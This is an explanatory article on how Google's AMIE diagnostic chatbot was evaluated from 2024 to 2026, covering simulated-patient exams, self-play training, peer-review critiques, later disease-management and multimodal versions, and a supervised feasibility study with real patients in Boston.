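# How Google's AMIE medical chatbot moved from simulated patients to a real clinic, 2024 to 2026

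## What AMIE is and how medical chatbots are tested

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an experimental Google chatbot that interviews people about their symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. AMIE became known through tests with simulated patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in text chats with AMIE and with primary care physicians. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales.

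Between April and November 2025, 100 real patients typed their complaints to AMIE before appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether these interviews could be done safely while a physician watched every chat live. They also assessed the quality of the conversations and what patients and clinicians thought of them. They did not try to measure whether the interviews improved care, and the study's design could not have shown this.

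### A research system under one name

AMIE is a research system, not a product, and Palepu (2026) wrote for Google in August 2026 that it needs more study before clinical use (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Google has not released AMIE's code or weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), a paper on AMIE in specialist medicine, attributes this to the safety implications of unmonitored use in medical settings. The Boston researchers wrote in the Lancet version of their paper that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", as quoted in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

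AMIE is the name of several systems, so a good score for one is only indirect evidence about another. The 2024 work used PaLM 2, an older Google model, and Tu and colleagues gave their version extra training on real and simulated medical conversations. The Boston version had no extra medical training. It was Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions and a set structure for the conversation. After 50 chats, the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. The 2026 video version uses two newer Gemini models and divides the work among three cooperating programs, one that talks, one that plans and one that watches and listens.

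### What a medical interview produces

A clinician seeing a 50-year-old woman with a three-week cough asks when it started, whether she coughs anything up, whether she has had a fever, whether she smokes and what medicines she takes. She might answer that she had a cold a month ago, has no fever, has never smoked and recently started a new blood pressure tablet. These answers make up her history. Tu and colleagues cite an estimate that in some settings clinicians reach 60–80% of diagnoses from the history alone, so a system that can only chat might still be useful.

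The clinician uses the history to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the complaint. For this patient, the list might be, in order, a lingering cough after a viral infection, a side effect of the tablet (one common class of blood pressure drugs causes a dry cough), asthma, acid reflux and pneumonia. Researchers score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. If the tablet is the cause, this list counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3. The same system can have modest top-1 accuracy and very high top-7 accuracy because the second measure counts more entries, so readers need to know which k a figure uses.

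The clinician then proposes a management plan, which covers tests, treatment and follow-up. In this case, the clinician might change the tablet, hold off on a chest X-ray, and ask the patient to come back if she gets a fever or is still coughing in a month. A plan has to suit the patient's wishes and what the health system can offer, and sometimes the right decision is to watch and wait. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, point out that two physicians with the same patient and information may decide differently because their circumstances differ. This makes plans harder to grade than diagnoses.

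The Boston version of AMIE took patients through this in five phases:

1. It collected basic details and the main complaint.
2. It took the history, choosing each question according to the diagnoses it was considering and the information it still lacked.
3. It tested its leading explanations with further questions, then summarized what it had understood so that the patient could correct it.
4. It presented possible diagnoses, worded tentatively, as things to discuss with the clinician.
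5. It answered remaining questions until the patient chose to stop.

The software kept running notes with a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of gaps and a draft plan. Patients and clinicians saw the possible diagnoses but not the management plan, which the researchers stored for grading later.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test gives the system a finished case report and asks for a differential diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case and wrote a list of diagnoses unaided. Each then revised their list, one using search engines and standard references, the other using those and AMIE.

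A test like this can show whether a system names the right diagnosis when someone else has already gathered the facts, but not whether the system would have gathered them itself. A written version of the cough case mentions the new tablet in the second sentence, whereas in a clinic somebody has to think to ask about it. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their cases "diagnostic puzzles", and are very cautious about what the results imply for AMIE as a standalone tool.

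A simulated clinical exam requires the chatbot to question the patient. Medical schools have long used this format, called the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which a student interviews a patient actor, makes decisions about care, and is marked on a fixed scale. A patient actor, or "standardized patient", is a person trained to play a patient from a written case. In a chatbot study, AMIE and a physician each interview an actor with the same case, and evaluators score both. Google also uses simulated patients, which are language models playing the part, to train and tune AMIE, but they do not replace the actors in these exams.

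This kind of test can show whether the chatbot gathers and uses a patient's history as well as a physician working under the same conditions. Scoring is relatively unambiguous because the case writers set the correct diagnosis in advance.

The exam cannot show how the chatbot would do with the people who come to a clinic. Most of the cases in the study by Tu and colleagues assumed that the patient had a disease, whereas most assessment in primary care consists of ruling disease out. The physicians in the study also had to conduct whole consultations by typing, which few of them would do in ordinary practice. For a later exam by video, described in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to separate the physical signs that actors can perform, such as wincing when pressing on the stomach, from those they cannot, such as a swollen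 gland.

The Boston study is a third kind, a prospective single-arm feasibility study. "Prospective" means that the researchers set their questions and measures before following patients forward in time. "Single-arm" means that every participant gets the intervention. Such a study can show whether a working clinic can run these interviews from start to finish without the supervising physician having to stop them.

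Real patients behave in ways that trained actors following a scripted case do not. Brodeur and colleagues list varied ways of communicating, unpredictable complaints, anxiety, and uneven familiarity with medicine and computers. In Boston, two people who began a chat wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had one related to mental health. The study excluded both topics, so neither person could continue.

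A single-arm study cannot show whether patients do better with the chatbot than without it, because every patient uses it. Writing for Google, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that, without a controlled comparison, the study does not support quantitative claims about efficacy. The Boston paper does compare AMIE with clinicians. Physicians graded AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the clinicians who saw the same patients, without knowing which were which. But all of those patients had used the chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether using it helped them. The same limitation applies to Google's announcement of the Lancet paper, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study can make such an improvement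 plausible, but it cannot measure it without ordinary visits for comparison.

To measure an intervention's effect, researchers need a randomized controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to the intervention or to a comparison such as usual care. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, illness and even unrecorded traits, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the intervention. A trial could show, for instance, whether people with a three-week cough get the right treatment sooner when their clinician has a chatbot's summary. In February 2026, Google announced a nationwide trial of its conversational AI with the US healthcare provider Included Health (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*).

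Even a good trial does not show whether its result holds for software versions or levels of supervision it did not test. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for drugs because a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while the Boston team changed the underlying model halfway through an eight-month study.

The word "randomized" needs careful reading, because the exams with patient actors are also randomized and are described that way in their summaries. In the study by Tu and colleagues, AMIE and the physician took each case in random order. Nobody's medical care depended on that order, and the result is a fair comparison of exam performance, not of patient outcomes.

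### The studies in order

Google's researchers usually post a preprint, a version of a paper released before a journal has reviewed it. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) came out as a preprint fifteen months before *Nature* published it. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) also appeared in a journal fifteen months after its preprint. The table gives both dates for each main AMIE study that has two.

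| What the study tested | Who or what supplied the cases | Dates | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases | Published case reports | Preprint 2023; *Nature*, April 2025 | McDuff and colleagues |
| Diagnostic interviews by text chat | Patient actors | Preprint January 2024; *Nature*, April 2025 | Tu and colleagues |
| Disease management over several visits | Patient actors | Preprint March 2025; *Nature*, June 2026 | Liévin and colleagues |
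| Interviews that include images and documents | Patient actors | 2025 | Schaekermann and Chen |
| Physician oversight after the chat | Patient actors | 2025 | Schaekermann and Chen |
| Interviews before clinic appointments (the Boston study) | Real patients | Run April to November 2025; preprint March 2026; *Lancet*, October 2026 | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Live video consultations | Patient actors | August 2026 | Nagda and colleagues |

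The studies' journal publication dates don't reflect the order in which the work was done. *Nature* published the first study with patient actors in April 2025, the same month the Boston study began. It published the disease management study in June 2026, more than six months after the last Boston patient finished, but that study's preprint came out before the first Boston patient started.

In March 2026 Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam said the text-only chat was a limitation of the Boston study and suggested adding voice or video. Testing went back to patient actors for the video version that followed in August, because nobody had yet shown that AMIE could perform at a physician's level while watching and listening to someone in real time.

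Simulations also help decide which patients a clinic study can take. The Boston researchers turned away people with mental health complaints because, they said, no earlier simulation had validated AMIE for psychiatric concerns. One of the five groups of cases in the 2026 video exam covered neurology and psychiatry.

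## How AMIE was first tested on patient actors

AMIE's first test used written cases rather than real patients or actors. The table shows how AMIE and 20 clinicians performed on the 302 case reports that McDuff and colleagues gave them.

| Who wrote the list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search engines and references | 24.3% | 44.5% |
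| Clinicians with those tools and AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE helped clinicians more than searching did when their whole list of possible diagnoses was counted. They added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases after consulting AMIE, compared with 37 after a search. For the top diagnosis on the list, AMIE and searching helped about equally. Clinicians using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone, so a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to its users' accuracy. In the next study, AMIE had to gather the facts itself.

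### Training by self-play

Tu and colleagues built their version of AMIE by training PaLM 2 further on medical material. This included licensing exam questions, clinicians' summaries of hospital notes, and transcripts of about 89,000 conversations between American doctors and their patients. The transcripts had two drawbacks: they covered too few conditions, and real speech is full of slang, interruptions and vague references. The researchers therefore had AMIE generate practice conversations through self-play, a method in which a system learns by playing every side of a game, or in this case a consultation. The process had five steps:

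1. **Writing a case.** The software took a medical condition and searched the web for its typical patients, symptoms and treatment. PaLM 2 discarded irrelevant passages, and AMIE turned the rest into a description of one patient, with a diagnosis and a management plan.
2. **Playing the consultation.** AMIE took three parts. The simulated patient had the case description and instructions to answer honestly. The doctor knew nothing about the patient and could ask no more than two questions at a time. A moderator decided when the conversation was over.
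3. **Criticizing it.** AMIE then acted as a critic that knew the true diagnosis, and suggested how the doctor could have asked better questions, shown more empathy or explained more clearly.
4. **Trying again.** The doctor interviewed the same patient from the beginning, with the earlier conversation and the criticism to draw on. AMIE went through this cycle of criticism and revision twice.
5. **Retraining.** The researchers threw out conversations in which the doctor had failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and trained AMIE on the others. The new version then went back to step 2.

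Tu and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 the inner loop, which improves the conversations without changing the model. Retraining the model completes the outer loop.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. AMIE had four conversations about each of 613 common conditions and two about each of 4,617 less common ones, so nearly four-fifths of its practice was on the less common group. This was a sensible way to cover a lot of medicine, but the resulting mix was very different from the complaints seen in a primary care clinic.

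In one published example of the critic's feedback, the simulated patient was a 55-year-old data entry clerk with a numb right hand, caused by carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a nerve is squeezed at the wrist. In the first conversation, the doctor asked whether her hand was weak and whether her neck hurt. The critic recommended asking which fingers were weak and whether moving her neck changed the symptoms. It also suggested a reassuring sentence for the start of the conversation. In the second attempt, the doctor used that sentence word for word and asked both recommended questions.

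But as Tu and colleagues point out, the critic missed the main problem, which was that the doctor should have recommended an in-person examination. The second conversation was worse in this respect, because the doctor no longer told the patient to see someone if her hand was no better in four to six weeks.

Peter Szolovits, a *Nature* referee for *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, had expected a system trained on its own output to get worse. The researchers replied in the peer review file that every generated case came with a known diagnosis, which let them filter out the failures. Empathy and clarity had no known correct answers, so for those they relied on instructions that clinical experts had helped develop.

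The direct evidence that the criticism helped is that AMIE rated 1,142 simulated conversations higher after revision than before. This evidence is weak because AMIE was grading its own practice, although its ratings of the later exam conversations matched the specialists' verdicts about as well as individual specialists' ratings did. It is unclear how much self-play contributed to the exam results. Google's later Boston version had no self-play training.

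### What AMIE did before each reply

The 2024 version of AMIE followed a fixed series of steps each time the patient sent a message. It first summarized the symptoms the patient had and did not have, along with the medical and family history. From this summary it produced a working differential diagnosis, noted what information was missing, and assessed its confidence and the urgency of the problem.

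AMIE then drafted a reply, usually with further questions to fill the gaps. If the situation looked dangerous, the draft could tell the patient to go to an emergency room. Finally, AMIE checked the draft against the conversation, correcting factual errors and repetition, and adjusted the tone and layout. One referee thought this step was in the wrong place. The researchers compared the step to checking your own work before handing it in.

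The patient saw only the finished reply. The running notes in the Boston version contain much the same information, so this part of the design stayed in use after the model it was built for was replaced.

### How the exam worked

The exam used 159 cases: 75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK. Twenty primary care physicians took part, ten in India and ten in Canada, with a median of seven years in practice after training. The 20 patient actors were also split between India and Canada.

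For each case, an actor had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. The actors were told to finish within 20 minutes and did not know which one they were talking to. AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human. After each chat, AMIE or the physician submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, with recommendations on tests, treatment, follow-up and whether the patient needed a video call or an in-person visit.

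The actors then rated each consultation on 26 scales, which covered such things as politeness, listening and explaining. Three specialist physicians from the relevant field and region rated each case on 32 scales, which also covered the quality of the history, the diagnoses and the plan. They read the transcript and the submitted answers, and had the answer key for the case. The researchers used the majority verdict or the median of the three specialists' ratings.

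The scales came from published guidance on good communication and from two British sources, a Royal College of Physicians exam and a General Medical Council questionnaire that patients fill in about their doctors. The researchers called the combined set a pilot framework that needed further validation.

In one published case, the patient is a 45-year-old smoker who felt pressure in her chest two hours ago. The pain has gone, but her father had a heart attack in his fifties. The physician listed five possible diagnoses and AMIE listed ten, and both put a heart condition first. The physician told her to go to the nearest emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE told her to get examined immediately even though the pain had gone, explained why, and described the tests she could expect. One pair of chats doesn't show how the two compare on average, but the specialists could record these differences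 on their rating scales.

### The scores

AMIE's lists contained the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians' lists at every length from one entry to ten. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate, was 0.0017 for one-entry lists and 0.0003 or lower for every longer list. Tu and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves and gave no percentages in the text to compare with the 59.1% from the written cases.

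A diagnosis counted as correct even if a specialist judged it only closely related to the right answer and possibly helpful in reaching it. AMIE still led when the researchers counted only exact matches. Its lists were also longer than the physicians', which averaged 5.36 conditions, and a referee asked whether this had given it an advantage. When the researchers cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the physician's list for the same case, AMIE was still significantly ahead at every k.

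AMIE's lead varied by specialty. It was statistically significant at every list length in respiratory and internal medicine, but in neurology only for lists of six or more diagnoses. The difference was not significant in cardiology, gastroenterology, or the combined group of obstetrics, gynecology and urology, which was the only group where AMIE did not at least match the physicians. Each specialty group had 15 to 33 cases, too few to say where AMIE is strong or weak.

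The specialists scored AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 rating scales. The other two, which both matter for safety, were whether the patient was rightly told to seek a video call or an in-person visit and whether the answers were free of invented facts. AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly on these two scales, but that does not show they were equally safe. The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 scales. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, a question that applied in only 46 cases.

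Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) announced the work for Google in *AMIE* in January 2024, while it was still a preprint. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, had fewer cases than the published version and only one specialist rating for each, so many readers first saw slightly different numbers.

| | Preprint, January 2024 | *Nature*, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 149 | 159 |
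| Specialists in the pool | 23 | 33 |
| Specialists rating each case | 1 | 3 |
| Specialist scales on which AMIE scored significantly higher | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Actor scales on which AMIE scored significantly higher | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Groups of specialties in which AMIE matched or beat the physicians | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The researchers added the extra cases and ratings in response to the referees. One referee had called the lack of information about repeat ratings "a major weakness", and the researchers collected two more ratings for each case. The result still held with the added data, so the *Nature* figures are the ones to use.

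Tu and colleagues also examined why AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. They had AMIE write a list of diagnoses from the transcript of each physician consultation. These lists were about as accurate as the ones it wrote after its own interviews, so AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians did but was better at using it to make a diagnosis.

Another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, graded these lists, and it was a less sensitive judge than the specialists. By its grading, AMIE's lead over the physicians reached significance only for lists of four or more. Still, the finding fits what Alan Karthikesalingam, one of the study's leaders, told *Nature*'s reporters at the time. The result "in no way means that a language model is better than doctors" at taking a history, he said, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Is Google’s healthcare AI more human than human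 physicians?*

### How much typing held the physicians back

Physicians are used to taking a history face to face, by telephone or by video, and usually write to patients about prescriptions or test results. The physicians in this exam had two practice sessions with the chat software, whereas AMIE's developers had designed and trained it for typed consultations. The physicians also could not learn from a patient's face, voice and movements as they normally would, and could show warmth only in writing.

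In his review, Szolovits doubted that typing messages back and forth would be a natural way for patients to consult anyone, human or machine, except in very limited circumstances. The researchers answered that text had allowed a randomized, blinded comparison and was the most natural medium for a language model. AMIE and the doctors therefore both worked by text, a format that suited AMIE.

The handicap probably affected the communication ratings most. AMIE's replies were significantly longer than the physicians' and better organized, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it seem that more time had gone into them. A physician typing under a 20-minute limit cannot easily write several neat paragraphs of explanation and sympathy. The exam did not measure how the same physicians would have scored for empathy if they had been able to speak.

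The diagnostic result is harder to attribute to the typed format. AMIE and the physicians took a similar number of turns and drew a similar number of words from the actors, and AMIE diagnosed as accurately from the physicians' transcripts as from its own, so typing did not stop the physicians from collecting the facts. It may have distracted them somewhat, and it ruled out a physical examination, which in a clinic might well have improved their lists of possible diagnoses.

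Given the same written conversation, this version of AMIE produced a better list of possible diagnoses than a typical primary care physician in the study. The result applies only to typed histories, so it is not evidence that AMIE would outperform those physicians in their own consulting rooms.

### Patients who knew their lines

The actors were medical students, doctors in training and nurse practitioners with experience of such exams. Tu and colleagues warn that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than ordinary patients would.

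The chest pain case shows this. In both chats the actor mentioned a heavy feeling in her left arm, a classic warning sign of heart trouble, although neither AMIE nor the physician had asked about her arm. A real patient might not have thought to mention it. The script also did not guarantee that AMIE and the physician received the same information. The actor said she had once had gallstones when AMIE asked about her medical history, but did not mention them when the physician asked what medical conditions she had, although gallbladder disease was one of the alternative diagnoses in the answer key.

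A peer reviewer pressed the researchers on patients who struggle to read and write messages or describe their illness clearly. The researchers responded with another experiment, in which a language model replaced the actors and replayed all 159 cases in seven styles: normal, worried, exaggerating, chatty, angry, easily offended, and speaking poor English.

AMIE's accuracy held up with worried and chatty patients. It fell significantly with exaggerators and easily offended patients when the automatic grader checked AMIE's answers against the main diagnosis in the answer key. It also fell significantly with angry patients on the shorter lists of diagnoses. The biggest drop came with patients who had poor English. Tu and colleagues call AMIE "robust" across most of these personalities, which seems generous given their own tests. The referee would recommend the paper only if it included the poor-English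 result, because of what that result implied for fair access to care.

A language model imitating a recent immigrant shows only roughly how such a patient would write. The result is best read as a warning about a group that the exam with actors had not tested.

The blinding was also weaker than the term "double-blind" implies. The researchers delayed AMIE's replies so that their speed would not reveal it, but its style was still noticeably different from the physicians'. Szolovits suggested asking the actors to guess which they had been talking to. The researchers had not done this, and they conceded that the actors could often have told the difference. Actors who suspected they were talking to a machine may have rated it higher or lower for that reason, but nobody measured the effect.

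Finally, because the actors were not ill, they were better able to judge whether a doctor had been polite than whether a frightened patient would have felt at ease.

### The choice of cases and judges

The strongest criticism in the peer review file for *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* was that only three of the patients in the original 149 cases had no disease. The referee who raised this wrote that ruling out disease makes up well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care. The referee argued that a chatbot built to find diagnoses could do harm if healthy people used it freely, by creating "a population that believes it has serious pathology" and seeks tests it does not need.

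The researchers agreed this was an important limitation and added ten cases, nearly all of them patients with nothing new to worry about, such as one whose constipation had already cleared up. AMIE appeared to do better than the physicians on these too, but with only ten cases the difference was not statistically significant, so the exam provides very little evidence about false alarms.

The rest of the list was not a sample of ordinary practice either. It included asthma, migraine and high blood pressure, but also nerve damage from lead poisoning, a late form of syphilis and several cases of tuberculosis. Google's researchers gave the two exam laboratories, in Canada and India, only general guidance to cover the main body systems, draw on lists of common complaints and prefer problems suited to a text consultation. Leaving the details to the laboratories reduced the risk of tuning AMIE to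 the test. The researchers reasonably considered a representative sample of primary care infeasible for this kind of exam, but without one the scores are not an estimate of AMIE's accuracy in a clinic.

The same referee objected to having specialists judge generalists. Specialists mostly see people already known to be ill, and may look more favorably on long lists of possible diagnoses and further tests than a family doctor would. The researchers replied that specialists were the most demanding judges available, that the laboratories had set the correct diagnoses in advance, and that AMIE and the physicians faced the same standard. Setting the diagnoses in advance largely answers the objection for the accuracy figures. The shared standard is a less convincing defense of the ratings of plans and thoroughness, because it can still favor whichever side answers more like a specialist.

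Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors. The outside specialists' blinded ratings offer some protection against bias. So does the published peer review, which shows that the researchers added data that could have weakened their result.

The exam also included no children, psychiatric cases or patients followed over time, and it was not designed to cover people with several illnesses at once. Each actor brought one problem to one typed conversation, with no photographs or test results to interpret. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a later version of AMIE that managed patients over several visits.

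## How later simulations widened the tasks

Between March 2025 and August 2026, Google's researchers reported testing four more versions of AMIE in simulated clinical exams. They designed one to manage an illness over several visits, another to look at photographs and test results, a third to leave medical advice to a physician, and the last to talk with patients by video.

### Managing an illness over several visits

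A patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure needs a clinician to choose a drug, check whether it works and change it if it causes problems. Liévin and colleagues built a version of AMIE for this kind of continuing care. They also wanted its advice to be specific enough to act on. The earlier AMIE might have recommended "an antibiotic", but this version names the drug, dose and length of treatment.

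A good plan takes more computing time than a patient in a chat will wait for, so the researchers split the work between two programs. A dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within seconds. A management agent works out the plan in the background and can take up to a minute. It has three steps:

1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient and uses them to search 627 guideline documents from two British publishers. The whole collection is too long for the model to read at once, so it works with about six documents.
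2. It drafts four separate plans. For each one, it analyzes the case, sets goals, and then chooses tests and treatments, citing the guidelines behind them.
3. It merges the drafts into a single plan, which the dialogue agent uses to steer the conversation.

The researchers acknowledged in the *Peer Review File* that the plan can fall a few messages behind the chat, but AMIE writes a final version from the full conversation once it ends.

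The exam had 100 cases with three visits each. At the second and third visits, the actors reported how the treatment had gone and provided any new test results. In many scripts, the patient had several illnesses or withheld information. Each actor went through a case twice by text chat, in random order, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. The physicians could take notes and reread the earlier chats, and both the physicians and AMIE could consult the guidelines. Three specialists then rated each visit without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had conducted it.

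| Share of cases rated favorably (AMIE / physicians) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Tests precise enough | 98% / 87% | 99% / 82% | 98% / 82% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The physicians did about as well as AMIE on some other measures, such as choosing relevant guidelines and avoiding inappropriate tests.

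Liévin and colleagues sum up the result by calling AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians. In clinical trials, a new treatment is non-inferior if the data rule out its being worse than the old one by more than a set margin, which is the largest shortfall the researchers decided in advance to accept. Suppose that in a trial the old treatment cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 78%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If the data rule out a true shortfall of more than 7 points, the new treatment is non-inferior. If the trial was so small that the true shortfall could be 15 points, non-inferiority has not been shown, even though the difference between 80% and 78% is not statistically significant.

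Liévin and colleagues do not give a non-inferiority margin in their statistical methods. They tested for differences and found none that significantly favored the physicians. Where AMIE and the physicians scored about the same, this is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority trial would provide. This limitation hardly matters for the measures in the table, on which AMIE scored significantly higher.

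One of the published p-values looks wrong. AMIE gave appropriate follow-up advice in 100% of second visits and the physicians in 97%, with a reported p-value below 0.001. A difference of three cases in 100 is far too small to produce such a low value on the test the researchers used. A referee had questioned a similar figure in the preprint.

The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, used 10 specialist raters, and the version published in *Nature* used 30. AMIE's lead over physicians on the appropriateness of the whole plan was significant only at the first visit in the preprint, but with the additional ratings it was significant at all three. The discussion in the *Nature* version still describes the physicians as catching up at later visits, which no longer matches the results.

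### Doubts about the comparison

The physicians worked in Canada and India, but the guidelines were British, and the model answers in the scripts followed them. A referee asked whether the physicians would have scored better if judged against local guidelines. The researchers point out in the final paper that the physicians had the documents throughout the study and could read them for as long as they liked after each chat. But having access to a guideline is different from using it every day, and the exam gave credit for following the British ones.

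In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, called the comparison with clinicians "somewhat asymmetric" because AMIE's designers had built it to search the guidelines and organize its answers around them. She also noted that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans, rather than in clear differences in clinical correctness. The ratings for appropriate treatment suggest that AMIE was also more often correct, but the exam's reference plans followed the same guidelines.

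One of *Nature*'s referees read two complete sample cases and doubted that the physicians were a fair baseline. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the physician jumped to the conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the chat to other doctors, who were also concerned. The physician in the second case behaved much more like a normal doctor.

Two cases are too few to show how common poor performances were. The researchers agreed to publish all the scenarios with AMIE's answers, but the paper provides the physicians' conversations only for the two samples, so outsiders still cannot check the standard AMIE had to beat. They also cannot run AMIE themselves. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that this makes independent evaluation impossible.

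The same referee did get temporary access to AMIE and found it slow. Its many questions reminded the referee of a medical student without diagnostic abilities, because they did little to narrow down the possibilities.

The referee objected most persistently to mistakes in AMIE's written reasoning. For a patient with depression, AMIE's notes proposed explaining the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. This mistake did not reach the final plan, but the referee expected that mistakes would do so in other cases. The specialists' scores for final plans did not measure how often AMIE had reached a good plan through bad reasoning, and the researchers did not measure this separately. They list such errors among the problems to reduce before AMIE could be used with patients.

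The simulation also left out the main difficulty of management, which is how patients respond to a treatment plan over time. The scripts fixed the patient's condition at the next visit in advance, so neither AMIE's plan nor the physician's could change it. The visits took place a day or two apart, although weeks or months passed in the story. No actor had to remember to take a drug or decide whether its side effects were tolerable.

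### Drug questions and newer models

Liévin and colleagues tested knowledge of medicines separately with RxQA, a new set of 600 multiple-choice questions. Gemini drafted the questions from official American and British drug information. Pharmacists in both countries then revised the questions, rated their difficulty and chose the correct answers. Three primary care physicians in each country took the same test as AMIE, first from memory and then with the drug information. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

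| RxQA questions | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, from memory | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Easier, with drug information | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder, from memory | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Harder, with drug information | 57.9% | 47.8% |

AMIE's lead was statistically significant only on the harder questions, and even with the drug information it got about two in five of those wrong. That isn't an estimate of how often it would make prescribing errors, because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini needed the drug information to answer, which probably made the set harder than typical practice. In real care, a pharmacist also often helps with decisions about medicines.

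Cheng-Kuang Wu, another of the referees, worried that questions written by Gemini might favor AMIE, which ran on the same model. The researchers responded by testing other companies' models. On the American questions, with drug information, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.3%, the same as an AMIE built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. This eased Wu's concern but also suggested that AMIE's special design was adding little.

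Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own roughly matched the AMIE built on it. In a re-creation of the exam with language models as patients and graders, plain Gemini 2.5 Flash held better conversations than the actor-tested version of AMIE, which ran on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding AMIE's structure to Gemini 2.5 Flash improved it little or not at all. In a separate experiment, however, searching the guidelines did improve the management agent's plans.

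A third referee asked whether newer general models had already replaced AMIE. In the published discussion, the researchers accept that their findings call into question whether some of the extra training and the multi-agent setup are strictly necessary as general models improve. The exam is therefore better evidence of what language models can do than of the value of AMIE's particular design. This also makes the decision to run the Boston study with a model that had no extra medical training look reasonable.

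The simulation study took place before the test with real patients, although *Nature* published it afterward. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who made a similar point about general models, mistakenly described the study as a return to simulation after the test with real patients had shown weaknesses in AMIE's plans.

### Looking at photographs and test results

In a text-only chat, a patient has to describe a rash in words or copy out laboratory results by hand. According to Saab and Freyberg's *AMIE gains vision* (2025), people already send photographs and documents through messaging apps, but nobody had explored how a system like AMIE could use them during a consultation. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that can ask for photographs and documents and interpret them. This version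 runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a publicly available model.

The system keeps a written record of the consultation, which the researchers call its state. The record contains a profile of the patient, a working differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. The consultation has three phases: taking the history, presenting diagnoses and a plan, and answering questions. During the first phase, the software repeatedly has the model assess whether the record contains enough for a reasonable differential diagnosis. If not, AMIE asks a question about one of the gaps; otherwise, the consultation moves to the next phase.

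Suppose a patient reports an itchy patch on her arm. The possible diagnoses might include ringworm and eczema, but information about the patch's appearance would be missing, so AMIE would ask for a photograph. If the picture was unclear, it could ask for another in better light or from a different angle. The software would then have the model describe the rash's shape, color and distribution before drawing conclusions. A ring with a clear center would make ringworm more likely. AMIE would ask a few more questions to check its leading explanations, then present them and point to the features in the photograph supporting each. For a patient with heart symptoms, it might ask for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

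The Boston chatbot was developed from this design, so its phases and running notes are very similar, but it used only text.

The researchers tested whether tracking the state helped by running simulated conversations with and without it on the same model. Top-1 accuracy rose from 89% to 98% in cases with clinical documents, from 75% to 84% with one set of skin photographs, and from 20% to 28% with ECGs. Language models played the patients and graded the answers, so these figures are only a rough guide. The gain may also have been smaller in Boston, where AMIE ran on newer models. Liévin and colleagues' experiments suggest that newer models need less added structure, though they tested a different kind.

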